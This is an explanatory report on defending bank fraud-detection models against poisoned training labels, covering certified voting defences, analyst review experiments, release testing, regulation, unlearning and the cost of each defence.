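Banks usually raise alerts when a score reaches a chosen threshold, not by majority vote, but the counting argument still works if the bank averages the models' scores. Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the training data, give scores between 0 and 1, and the bank flags payments with an average of at least 0.20. One bad row can change the average by at most 0.01. A theft that scores 0.35 therefore stays flagged despite any 15 bad rows, and an honest payment that scores 0.12 stays unflagged despite any seven.

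The random forest of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues already has some of this protection. Twenty missed frauds would enter about four of its 100 trees on average, and four trees can move the average score by at most 0.04. The forest has no such protection against false fraud reports, which enter every tree.

The argument is harder to apply if investigators check only the highest-scoring payments each day. Poison that raises the scores of many honest payments can push a theft off their list without changing the theft's own score. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many decisions a single attack can change at once. That count is closer to what a bank needs, but it covers changes to labels rather than to positions in a ranking.

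Aggregated features cause a more serious problem. A theft changes the customer's averages, which appear in the training rows for her later payments. If the bank assigns payments to parts at random, one theft can affect several models. In Gosch and colleagues' general version of the theorem, the number of poisoned items multiplied by the number of parts each can affect must not exceed the limit. If a theft affects its own row and the next four, it can affect up to five parts, so a limit of 19 covers only three thefts.

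Putting all of a customer's payments in the same part helps, because the certificate then counts affected customers instead of payments. Against a thief with 30 victims, as in the Politecnico simulations, the bank would need 61 parts. But features shared between customers, such as recent fraud at a shop's card terminal, would still carry the effect of a theft into other parts.

The certificate also does not cover changes to the history used to score the payment. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting protects against altered inputs only if the alteration would fail without poisoned training data. If the first €400 theft changes the victim's history enough for clean models to accept a second one, the certificate can be valid even though the second theft succeeds.

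### Certificates for decision trees

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents a tool that certifies an ordinary decision tree instead of replacing it with a vote. The tool, called Antidote but unrelated to the network defence of the same name, assumes that an attacker planted up to r of the training rows and calculates the range of results that the tree could give without them.

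In their small example, nine training points reach one branch, and seven of them are white. If an attacker planted up to two of the nine, the white share of the rest is between 5/7 and 1, so the branch predicts white whichever points were planted. The tool also tracks whether removing points could change how the tree divides the data. For one handwritten digit, it proved in 90 seconds that up to 192 planted images could not have changed the prediction. Checking every possible training set would have meant training about 10<sup>432</sup> trees.

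*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended the method to wrong labels and missing rows. The user can also specify which rows might be wrong, which suits missed fraud well. For example, a bank could ask what would happen if up to 20 transfers to new payees were frauds labelled "legitimate". Suppose a branch of the decision tree contains 100 such transfers, ten of them labelled "fraud". If the tree's branches stay the same, the true fraud share is between 10% and 30%. An alert threshold of 5% gives the same decision throughout that range, but with a threshold of 20% the decision depends on how many labels are wrong.

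If the tool can't prove that a decision is safe, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated range may be wider than the real one. Both methods also certify single decision trees, whereas a bank's random forest or XGBoost model combines many.

### The limits of learning under targeted poisoning

Recent theory suggests that some payments will always be hard to protect. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees the training data and the case he wants the model to get wrong, then changes a share η of the training rows. If no available model is perfect on clean data, the smallest extra error that a learner can guarantee is about

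√(dη)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. If some model in the family is perfect on clean data, the error is about dη, which is much smaller when poison is rare. Fraud detection belongs in the first group, because some frauds look exactly like honest payments.

The square root comes from cases that are nearly evenly balanced. If a kind of payment is fraud about half the time, a good learner must switch from "legitimate" to "fraud" as the fraud share in its data rises from about √η below 50% to about √η above it. An attacker who can shift the share by η can therefore change the answer with a probability of about η/√η, or √η.

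A learner that makes no random choices does even worse on such cases. In a sample of 10,000 payments, the numbers of frauds and honest payments will typically differ by only about 100. An attacker can therefore reverse the majority by changing a little over 50 labels, and can do this for whichever case he has chosen. Hanneke and others showed earlier that an attacker can push the error of learners that make no random choices close to 100%. Randomised learners avoid this, even if the attacker knows their random choices.

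This is consistent with the certificates from partition voting, which makes no random choices after training. Those certificates cover only decisions where one answer has a clear lead in the vote, while the theory describes the worst cases. But a thief who imitates honest customers is aiming for payments on which the models disagree, and these are the hardest to certify.

The theorem's limit is also too loose to reassure a bank. With 20 missed frauds among ten million transfers and d = 100, √(dη) is about 1.4%, which is about 700 times the European fraud rate. When the constants in the proof are included, the limit exceeds 100%.

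Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study models that learn continuously while an attacker watches the model and adapts after every update. They calculate a limit on the average harm over a long period, assuming that each new row has the same small chance of being poisoned. So far they have done this for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. Because the limit applies to average harm, it does not guarantee that any single decision is unchanged by poison.

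*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that adjust their previous weights at each update, with a penalty for moving too far. If only a fixed number of updates are ever poisoned, a check that compares consecutive updates can guarantee that the model still converges on the right answer. If an attacker keeps poisoning a constant share of updates and pushes the data in a consistent direction, no choice of penalty can guarantee this in every case, because the poison can look just like a real change. Missed frauds fit the second case because they recur in every batch and their wrong labels all push the detector towards accepting similar payments.

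## What should people review before an updated detector goes live?

Before a bank retrains its detector, fraud analysts judge suspect payments so that the bank can correct wrong labels. The staff responsible for the detector then judge the retrained version and decide whether to release it. Both groups can miss poison. In two experiments, professional analysts recognised at most half of the frauds they reviewed. An update that catches more fraud overall can also miss more fraud of one kind than the version it replaces.

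### Which payments should analysts check?

A small random sample will probably contain no poison at all. Suppose 100 poisoned rows lie among 475,000 transfers, roughly the size of the Italian bank's dataset. If analysts check 1,000 transfers at random, the chance that they see at least one poisoned row is about

1 − (1 − 1,000/475,000)<sup>100</sup> = 19%

For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 14,000.

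The same effort is far more likely to find poisoned rows if the bank knows where to look. Suppose 5,000 of the transfers went to new payees at amounts above the customer's usual range, and 40 of the 100 poisoned rows are among them. A random sample of 1,000 from this group would contain eight poisoned rows on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 1 in 7,000. Even if the group held only five of the 100, the sample would have a 67% chance of containing at least one.

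Banks usually choose payments for review to stop current fraud rather than to find past mistakes. Some send analysts the payments that the detector is least sure about instead of those with the highest scores. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer whose detector scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The system approves everything below 500, which is 82.1% of payments, and rejects the 3.2% with the highest scores. Analysts review the rest, along with some payments that the retailer's own rules pick out, so they never see a fraud that scores below 500 unless it matches a rule.

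Another option is to show experts the most unusual payments. *A Natural Language Processing Approach for Financial Fraud Detection* (Fernández Rodríguez, Papale and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier system that does this and trains a random forest on the experts' answers. Like anomaly screening, this approach would miss thefts that resemble normal payments.

A bank can also look for the training rows that did most to change the detector. Suppose the old detector gave a copy of the €400 theft a score of 0.35 and the new one gives it 0.12. The bank can estimate how much each new row contributed to the fall and have analysts review the rows that contributed most. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses such estimates, called influence functions, to remove poison. If 20 similar missed frauds lowered the score together, leaving out any one of them may barely change it, so testing groups of similar rows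 should work better. The bank also needs a suspicious change to start from, which it can find by comparing the old and new detectors.

None of these methods replaces random checks, which can also find frauds that nobody thought to look for.

### How well do analysts recognise fraud?

The best evidence comes from two experiments in which the same three professional analysts reviewed payments from the retailer described above. All the payments were hard for the detector to classify. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the real fraud rate for such payments, 15%, and let analysts refer a payment to a senior colleague. In both experiments, the analysts first saw only the payment's details and the customer's history, and later also saw the detector's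 score.

| | 2021, no score | 2021, with score | 2022, no score | 2022, with score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payments reviewed | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Frauds recognised | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Honest payments rejected | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Seconds per payment | 60 | 45 | 79 | 51 |
| Referred to a senior analyst | – | – | 5.9% | 2.2% |

In the earlier test, showing analysts the score cut the share of correct decisions from 62% to 51%, about what a coin toss would achieve. On a small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed, agreement between pairs also fell, from 77% without the score to 63% with it, which is no more than chance alone would produce.

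The later test was more realistic, and its results were more favorable to the score. Analysts who had the score worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, but they did not find more fraud. Their overall accuracy with the score was 82%, lower than the roughly 85% they would have reached by approving every payment.

The drop in referrals is the most worrying result for poisoning. A referral often leads to further research or a call to the customer, and analysts who could see the score referred cases less than half as often. They also reported being certain of 24% of their decisions instead of 12%. If poison has lowered a theft's score, seeing that score could discourage an analyst from making the call that would expose the theft. Neither study gave analysts misleading scores, so how far they would defer to a poisoned detector is unknown. A bank could reduce the risk by having analysts record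 a first opinion before they see the score.

Explaining the score to analysts may not improve their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three common methods that list the features with the most influence on the score. The methods slowed analysts down without improving their decisions, though two of the three made the analysts significantly more confident. A newer system has a language model investigate each case and write up its reasons. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) warns banks not to treat such write-ups as evidence that the decision is right, and it did not test whether they help human analysts.

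Neither experiment measured fatigue, though it may have affected the results of the later one. Analysts approved 72% of payments in the first condition and 86% in one of the last, while the share of frauds they recognised fell from 49% to 30%. The researchers had deliberately added irrelevant explanations to that late condition, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so tiredness, practice and distraction could all explain the change. A bank can monitor its own analysts by slipping known frauds into their queue and counting how many they catch.

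These percentages are rough because they come from only three analysts and one retailer. But if analysts recognise half of the frauds they see, the chance of finding any poison in the random sample of 1,000 drops from 19% to about 10%.

### Why a careful theft can also pass a person

The record of the €400 theft would look to an analyst much like that of a deposit on a flat. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score did not help analysts find more fraud because the detector picks up the same signals that analysts do. If so, a thief who removes those signals fools both the detector and the analysts.

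Fernández Rodríguez and colleagues tested their fraud detector on transfers from a large Italian banking group. It caught 99% of simulated thefts of large sums with stolen login details, but only 50% when the simulated thief used the customer's own connection and took small amounts. The test covered only software, but a person looking at the same amounts and connection details would have little more information.

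Reviewers can call the customer to find out whether she made the payment, which the record does not show. They should use a phone number the bank held before the suspicious activity began, because a thief may have changed the one now on file. If a scammer may have persuaded her to pay, asking how she got the payee's account details may reveal more than asking whether she approved the transfer. The payee's bank may also know that the account is new, or that it receives money from many unrelated people.

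No one knows how often such inquiries reach the right answer. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst is always right and that each case takes ten minutes, but they tested neither assumption. The answers also become training labels, so a wrong one does lasting harm.

### Comparing the old and new detectors

Before release, the bank can run both detectors on the same live payments while only the old one has the power to stop any. Suppose the bank with ten million transfers a month does this for two weeks, with these results:

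| | New detector flags | New detector accepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old detector flags | 4,400 | 600 |
| Old detector accepts | 700 | 4,994,300 |

The new detector treats 1,300 transfers differently from the old one, although total alerts rose only from 5,000 to 5,100. The 600 transfers that the old detector flagged and the new one would accept deserve attention first, because missed frauds in the training data could have caused those changes.

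The 600 transfers that only the old detector flags are also the easiest to check. The old detector is still live, so its alerts go to investigators as usual, and the bank soon learns which were frauds. Suppose 12 were. The 700 transfers that only the new detector flags need extra checks, because the live system lets them through. If investigators check 200 of these at random and find four frauds, the 700 probably contain about 14.

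On these figures the new detector looks slightly better, since it catches about 14 frauds that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one caught. But if ten of those 12 were payments to new payees at three to five times the customer's average, the bank should hold the update and search the new training data for missed frauds of that pattern.

To see how many decisions change by chance, the bank can retrain the old detector on its old data with a different random seed. If that alone changes 1,000 decisions, the updated detector's total of 1,300 is weak evidence of a problem, though a cluster of frauds it no longer catches would still need an explanation.

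A list of changed decisions also leaves out scores that have moved without crossing the alert threshold. If the threshold is 0.20 and the score for one kind of theft has dropped from 0.60 to 0.25, the next update may let it through. The bank should also list the largest drops in score. If both detectors were trained on the same poisoned transactions, their scores will agree, so the comparison should include an older version trained on checked data.

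### Tests by customer group and a gradual release

Live payments contain too few frauds to test the detector on every group of customers, so the bank also needs simulated frauds and reliably labelled ones from past investigations. It can simulate frauds by altering real payments, as Paladini and colleagues did. It must keep the test cases out of the training data, and someone other than the detector's developers should design them, since developers will tend to test for the frauds they already had in mind.

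As in tests of a new batch, the bank needs separate results for each kind of fraud and each customer group. When Fernández Rodríguez and colleagues mixed their simulated frauds together, their detector caught 83%, but that overall figure doesn't show how weak it was against small thefts.

A modest number of cases can reveal a large change, because both detectors score the same cases. Suppose the bank tests both detectors on 50 simulated frauds against customers over 70. The new detector misses eight that the old one caught, and catches one that the old one missed. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

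The bank can then release the new detector to, say, a random 5% of customers before everyone else. This quickly shows whether honest customers face more false alarms. It is much less useful for measuring missed fraud, because with 200 known frauds a month, a 5% group would have about ten, and some of the reports would take more than 60 days to arrive. The main benefit is that a weakness in the new detector initially exposes only one customer in 20.

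The old version should stay ready for use throughout. This means keeping the model, its alert threshold and the code that computes its aggregated features, because an old model can give meaningless scores if a feature's definition has changed.

### What rules and guidance apply in December 2026?

None of the main US and EU rules prescribes this procedure for fraud detectors, but several cover parts of it.

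US banking regulators replaced their model-risk guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes the 2011 letter SR 11-7, which many older articles still cite. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore covers a random forest or XGBoost detector, but not simple hand-written rules or a language model that investigates cases.

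The guidance does not mention poisoning, but it describes testing a model on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, critically assessing data quality, and comparing the model with others. It also recommends review by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to start earlier, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, which is consistent with a gradual release. How often to validate depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, so the guidance doesn't settle whether each weekly retraining needs a full review.

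The guidance is also not binding. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

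OCC (2026) gives examiners a newer framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. It lists fraud detection among the uses and has sections on human control, data governance, testing and audit records. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a similar set of questions and risk tiers in September.

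The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, according to the wording quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) cover such borderline cases. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that, under the Commission's approach, the exception applies where fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A bank that mainly used the same score to decide who gets a loan could not rely on it.

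The classification matters because Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to include measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The Act does not require this of ordinary fraud detectors. The rules for high-risk systems on this list will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed them. Companies that use any AI system must still take measures to help their staff understand it.

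Article 9 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks since January 2025 to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. These changes presumably include replacing a fraud detector, but the article covers IT changes in general and sets no test for poisoned data.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is the most specific about poisoning, but it is voluntary. It gives banks shared terms and a list of possible defences, but leaves them to set their own release procedure.

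### Recovering when poison comes to light late

A bank may discover a missed fraud only after several detectors have trained on it. To repair the damage, it needs to know which detectors used it. For each training row, the bank should keep the features as they were at the time, the label, who or what assigned that label and when, and the versions of the detector that used the row.

Suppose the bank retrains on the first of each month and holds undisputed payments back for 60 days. A theft on 10 March enters the training data on 1 June, and an investigator discovers it on 20 July. The June and July detectors were trained on it, so the latest unaffected version is May's. The bank can go back to the May detector at once, but it will lose what the later ones learned about new frauds. It might prefer to keep the July detector and add a temporary rule for payments that resemble the theft.

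The 60-day hold also limits the indirect damage. Frauds that the June detector missed won't enter training until 1 August at the earliest, so the bank has time to recheck the payments it accepted. Without the hold, some of those frauds would already be in the July training data with wrong labels.

The bank then needs a new detector. The bank can correct the theft's label and any related ones it finds in a saved copy of the training data, then train from scratch on that copy. Banks that retrain every day or week can do this without much extra work.

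Machine unlearning, a possible shortcut, tries to remove the effect of chosen rows from a finished model. The evidence for using it against poison is poor. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and a language model. Each method received every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training, but none consistently matched retraining.

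Some methods helped against general damage. With 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Further training on only the clean images raised this to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining from scratch. Another method, which reversed the training steps for the poisoned images, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Further training typically failed against targeted poison, which is closer to what a thief would use.

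Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison can remain after unlearning, which they support with tests on simpler models. Poisoned rows move a model further than ordinary rows do, so undoing the change takes more computing. They also move it in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. The usual check on unlearning measures whether an outsider could tell that a row was in the training data. Most of the methods looked successful on this check even though traces of the poison remained.

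*MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning varied widely with the type of attack and its setting, even when the defender had identified all the poison. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), an attacker designed data that made unlearning slower, which removes its advantage over retraining.

Random forests are an exception, because a program can delete a training row from them exactly, leaving a forest equivalent to one trained without it. The method in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) keeps running counts at each branch of a tree and stores the training rows at the ends of the branches. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains that these records let the program remove a row without going back to the full training set. A later system, *DynFrs* (2024), can also add rows, so a bank could delete a theft labelled "legitimate" and add it back labelled "fraud". But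 these methods need specially built forests, so a bank would have to adopt one before it discovered the poison.

Neither exact deletion nor retraining removes poison that the bank hasn't found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, 2024) tested image classifiers with 1% bad training data and found that identifying 80% of the bad examples and retraining without them was not enough to undo the harm. One unlearning method, SSD, removed a hidden trigger when given only 10% of the poisoned images. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the poison.

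A hidden trigger is probably easier to remove than a set of varied thefts, because all the poisoned images share it. A bank that discovers one missed fraud should therefore look for others before it retrains, starting with payments to the same payee and from the same device.

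## What does each defence cost in fraud detection?

Defences lead to missed frauds, false alarms and extra work for bank staff, but researchers have measured few of these effects on payments. The main exception is training on artificial frauds, which raised false positives by 13% to 83% at the Italian bank. Screening can delete scarce examples of fraud, and holding payments back from retraining can leave a detector out of date, but the evidence for both is indirect.

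### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A system that accepted every transfer would be right 99% of the time and catch no fraud. The XGBoost detector that Paladini and colleagues tested caught 93.6% of frauds and flagged 5.03% of legitimate transfers. At this bank, it would catch 936 frauds and raise about 4,980 false alarms, so its accuracy would be 95%, lower than that of the system that accepts everything.

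Researchers who work with banks often fix the false-positive rate instead and compare detectors on recall. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* gives 5% as the usual limit for account applications, because wrongly flagged applicants may take their business elsewhere. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset paper on the same kind of fraud, points out that such a limit implicitly sets the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. Defences are easier to compare if the bank states those costs explicitly.

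### A common cost formula

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, add up the amounts of all missed frauds and a fixed review cost for every alert. They note that a bank could also count the trouble a false alarm causes the customer. With that included, the formula is

cost = amounts of missed frauds + r × alerts + h × false alarms

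where r is the cost of investigating an alert and h is the harm to a customer whose honest payment the bank has flagged. The illustrations below use €1,000 per fraud and €10 per review, as in one of Höppner and colleagues' examples, and an assumed €5 for h.

Catching one more fraud then saves €990 after the cost of the review, and each false alarm costs €15. Raising recall by one percentage point catches ten more frauds, which saves as much as 660 false alarms cost. That many false alarms would add two-thirds of a percentage point to the false-positive rate.

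The formula also tells the bank when to flag a payment. For a payment of amount A, flagging is cheaper when the chance of fraud exceeds

(r + h) / (A + h)

This is 1.5% for a €1,000 transfer and 3.7% for the €400 theft. The rule works only if the detector's scores are true probabilities, and often they aren't. If engineers trained a model on equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, a score of 0.10 would mean only about a 0.1% chance of fraud at this bank.

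Paladini and colleagues counted a missed fraud as about 97 false alarms because their data had that many legitimate transfers for each fraud. That is not far from the 66 implied by the prices above. But at the European rate of one fraud in 50,000 transfers, the same rule would count a missed fraud as about 50,000 false alarms. A bank should base this weight on money and harm, because a missed fraud doesn't cost more when fraud is rarer.

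The bank in these illustrations has far more fraud than a real one. At the European rate, its 100,000 transfers would include only two frauds. The XGBoost detector would save less than €2,000 and raise about 5,030 false alarms, which would cost €75,000. A real bank would need a much higher alert threshold, and a defence's costs might be quite different there.

The formula leaves out any later thefts that succeed because a missed fraud has poisoned the next detector. The published experiments don't show how much to add for this.

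### Losing rare frauds to a screen

Suppose the bank drops the most unusual 5% of its 100,000 transfers before retraining. Frauds tend to be unusual, so suppose half of them are in that 5%. The screen then removes 500 frauds and 4,500 legitimate transfers, and the next detector has half as many frauds to learn from.

If the bank instead drops the most unusual 5% of each class, it removes 50 frauds and 4,950 legitimate transfers. The total is still 5,000, but 950 frauds remain for training. The screens that Koh and colleagues tested set a separate threshold for each class in this way. The 50 removed frauds may still include most examples of a new method, because the first cases of a new fraud look unlike the rest.

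No published experiment measures how much such a screen reduces a fraud detector's recall. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest evidence. It used about 6.5 million records of payee accounts that bank customers had recently added. The task was to predict which accounts would receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days, and about 0.1% did.

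Models were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model catches many frauds with few false alarms. A perfect model scores 100, and random guessing would score about 0.1. XGBoost averaged 23.4 when retrained each month on three months of data (about 1,600 frauds), but 19.2 when retrained on only one month (roughly 540 frauds).

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the number of frauds, though the larger training sets also had more legitimate accounts and a longer history. A model trained once on three months of data and never updated averaged 19.9, slightly better than the model retrained on a single month. A screen that deletes most of the frauds could therefore cancel the benefit of retraining.

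A bank could also avoid choosing a percentage in advance. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) removes the most influential training examples in small steps and stops once the model no longer makes a known mistake. This should delete less clean data, but the bank must first find a payment that the detector gets wrong. An attacker could plant examples that trigger needless deletions, so the paper suggests a maximum number of deletions, beyond which people investigate.

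### Paying for extra false alarms

The second illustration applies the increases in false positives from the artificial-fraud defence to this bank, assuming that recall stays at 93.6%.

| System | Missed frauds | False alarms | Accuracy | Alerts that are fraud | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% | – | €1,000,000 |
| XGBoost rates | 64 | 4,980 | 95.0% | 1 in 6 | €148,000 |
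| 13% more false alarms | 64 | 5,650 | 94.3% | 1 in 7 | €158,000 |
| 83% more false alarms | 64 | 9,100 | 90.8% | 1 in 11 | €210,000 |

The defence would have to prevent about 10 frauds a month to be worthwhile at the lower increase, and 62 at the higher one. The undefended detector misses only 64 ordinary frauds, so the defence is worthwhile at the higher increase only if it also stops a substantial attack.

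Whether the defence is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on how often such attacks happen. In the Politecnico simulations, a thief with no knowledge took about €187,000 in two months from the bank using XGBoost, and the defence cut this to about €1,300. If each false alarm costs €15, the extra ones across the test period's roughly 170,000 transfers would have cost about €17,000 at the lower increase and €105,000 at the higher one. The defence would break even if the chance of such an attack in any two months were 9% at the lower increase or 57% at the higher one.

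These limits are rough, because 13% and 83% are the smallest and largest increases among the detectors, and the study doesn't report the increase for XGBoost. They still support a warning from Lunghi and colleagues that using a defence when there is no threat may reduce accuracy needlessly.

### Ten weeks of a new fraud

For the third illustration, suppose a new kind of theft begins, with ten cases a week of €1,000 each. The current detector misses eight in ten. After engineers retrain it on a week's cases, it misses two in ten. The bank retrains weekly, and the table compares the first ten weeks.

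| When cases enter the training data | Improved detector starts | Frauds missed | Amount lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| In the week they happen | End of week 1 | 26 | €26,000 |
| After four weeks, when confirmation is slow | End of week 5 | 50 | €50,000 |
| After a 60-day hold on every payment | End of week 10 | 80 | €80,000 |

A theft on day 7 isn't released until day 67, so the hold lasts until week 10. With the hold, the bank misses 54 more frauds than it would with prompt updates. Exempting confirmed frauds from the hold avoids these additional misses.

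The detector would still be late to learn about new honest behaviour. Suppose customers make 500 payments a week through a new instalment service, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them until it has learned about the service, then 5%. A nine-week delay would add 225 false alarms, costing about €3,400. On these figures, holding only the undisputed payments is much cheaper than holding everything.

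### How quickly do fraud detectors age?

In Amekoe and colleagues' tests, the model they never updated averaged 19.9 from January to August 2022, while the model retrained on three months of data averaged 23.4. By August the gap had widened, to 22.6 against 28.9. In March, though, the old model did better, 33.8 to 32.0, perhaps because earlier kinds of fraud had returned.

Getting labels sooner did not make up for a weaker method. An adaptive random forest that learned from each fraud as soon as its label arrived averaged only 14.2. XGBoost was retrained only once a full month's labels were available, and accounts counted as genuine only after 30 days. Because the algorithms differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

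In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an anomaly detector on the earliest 60% of IEEE-CIS, a public set of about 590,000 card payments, and tested it on four later periods. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its area under the precision-recall curve fell by 46%. But models trained on the later periods declined too, so the last payments may have been harder to classify. A random forest trained on fraud labels showed no significant loss.

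Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of 428 features in the same card data had shifted without a consistent loss of performance, so he left the dataset out of his main experiments. In those experiments, models that he never retrained were 29% accurate on network traffic after simulated changes, compared with 84% for models retrained on a schedule. On loan defaults, the figures were 49% and 70%.

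Dasari also measured the effect of a slow release. In an artificial stream of 10,000 examples, lengthening the delay from 11 to 520 examples lowered the accuracy of scheduled retraining by less than one percentage point when the pattern changed suddenly or gradually, and by 4.9 points when it kept switching back and forth. Labels arrived immediately in all these tests, so the tests don't show the effect of a 60-day wait for labels.

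Detectors for other kinds of crime can become outdated faster. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports that models trained in July and early August caught 60% to 75% of malicious programs in October, while models trained in September caught more than 95%. The precision of *MANTIS* (2025), a system that detects malicious websites, declined noticeably after 14 days without retraining.

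The Bank Account Fraud benchmark is a more controlled test. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) used a generative model to turn a bank's real account applications into six artificial datasets of a million rows each. In two of them, the patterns linking age to fraud change after the first six months. At a 5% false-positive rate, models trained on those six months caught less fraud in these two datasets than in comparable datasets without the change. The researchers built in the change, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how quickly real detectors get worse.

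### The cost of checks and approvals

In the third illustration, each week of delay lets through six more frauds, which cost €6,000. A week spent reviewing an update before release would cost the same. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that safety checks on fraud models must be efficient because companies replace these models so often. The retraining process for *ChequeMark* (2026), a cheque-fraud system, is only a proposal. It would wait for an alarm and then for approval. One of the alarms goes off only when the 30-day average of a performance score falls by more than 5%, which could add weeks to the delay.

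Drift alarms can also waste effort. When Dasari tried a standard drift detector on the IEEE-CIS card payments, false alarms used up its whole retraining allowance in 51 of 54 settings. Fraud was so rare that the detector could not distinguish ordinary swings in the error rate from real change. If a bank held back and investigated a batch after each alarm, most of that work would be wasted.

Random checks are expensive if their only purpose is to find poison. In the earlier example of a bank with ten million transfers, checking 2,000 transfers a month just below the alert threshold would find a missed fraud about every three months. At €10 a check, that is about €67,000 per fraud found. The checks also show how much fraud the detector is missing, which may be the better reason to pay for them.

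### Who gets the false alarms?

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. In the main Bank Account Fraud dataset, the most accurate models were more than three times as likely to flag an honest applicant over 50 as a younger one. If the overall false-positive rate is 5% and the younger group's rate is 0.3 times the older group's, the rates are about 3.3% for younger applicants and 10.8% for older ones. The older group would then receive about half of the false alarms, despite making up 23% of applicants. A defence that raised both rates by 83% would bring them to about 6% and 20%.

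The fraud rate among older applicants was also about twice as high. Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals may prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer them more credit. Honest older applicants would then resemble the identities criminals choose.

There are no comparable measurements for new customers or people with unusual payment habits, but the Politecnico detectors' features suggest that both groups are at risk. These features include whether the payee is new, how long ago the customer last used the same network, and how far the amount is from the customer's average. Every payee is new to a new customer, who also has no meaningful average. Someone who travels for work or has just moved house may trigger the same signals.

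Training on artificial frauds and screening for anomalies can both cause more false alarms about unusual honest payments. A 60-day hold delays the first evidence that a new customer's payments are legitimate.

For some of these people, €5 is far too low a value for h. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) explains that a false positive in account-opening fraud stops an honest person from getting an account. A blocked transfer could make a tenant late with the rent. A bank can use a higher h for such cases and report false alarms separately for new customers, for each age group and for people with irregular payments.

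Cleaning the data first won't necessarily make a detector fairer. *FR-Train* (2020) tested this on criminal-justice and census records with deliberately changed labels. Removing suspect data before applying methods meant to treat groups equally sometimes reduced both accuracy and fairness.

### Costs by defence

| Defence | Protects against | Main cost | Evidence for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly screening | Planted rows that look unusual | Loss of rare frauds and unusual honest payments | Inferred for payments; higher errors measured elsewhere |
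| Relabelling by similar rows | Isolated wrong labels | Confirmed frauds relabelled as legitimate | Inferred for payments; slightly higher error measured elsewhere |
| 60-day hold | Missed frauds that customers report later | Slow learning about new fraud and new services | Inferred; ageing of detectors measured on payments |
| Random checks | Missed frauds that nobody reports | Staff time and calls to honest customers | Inferred |
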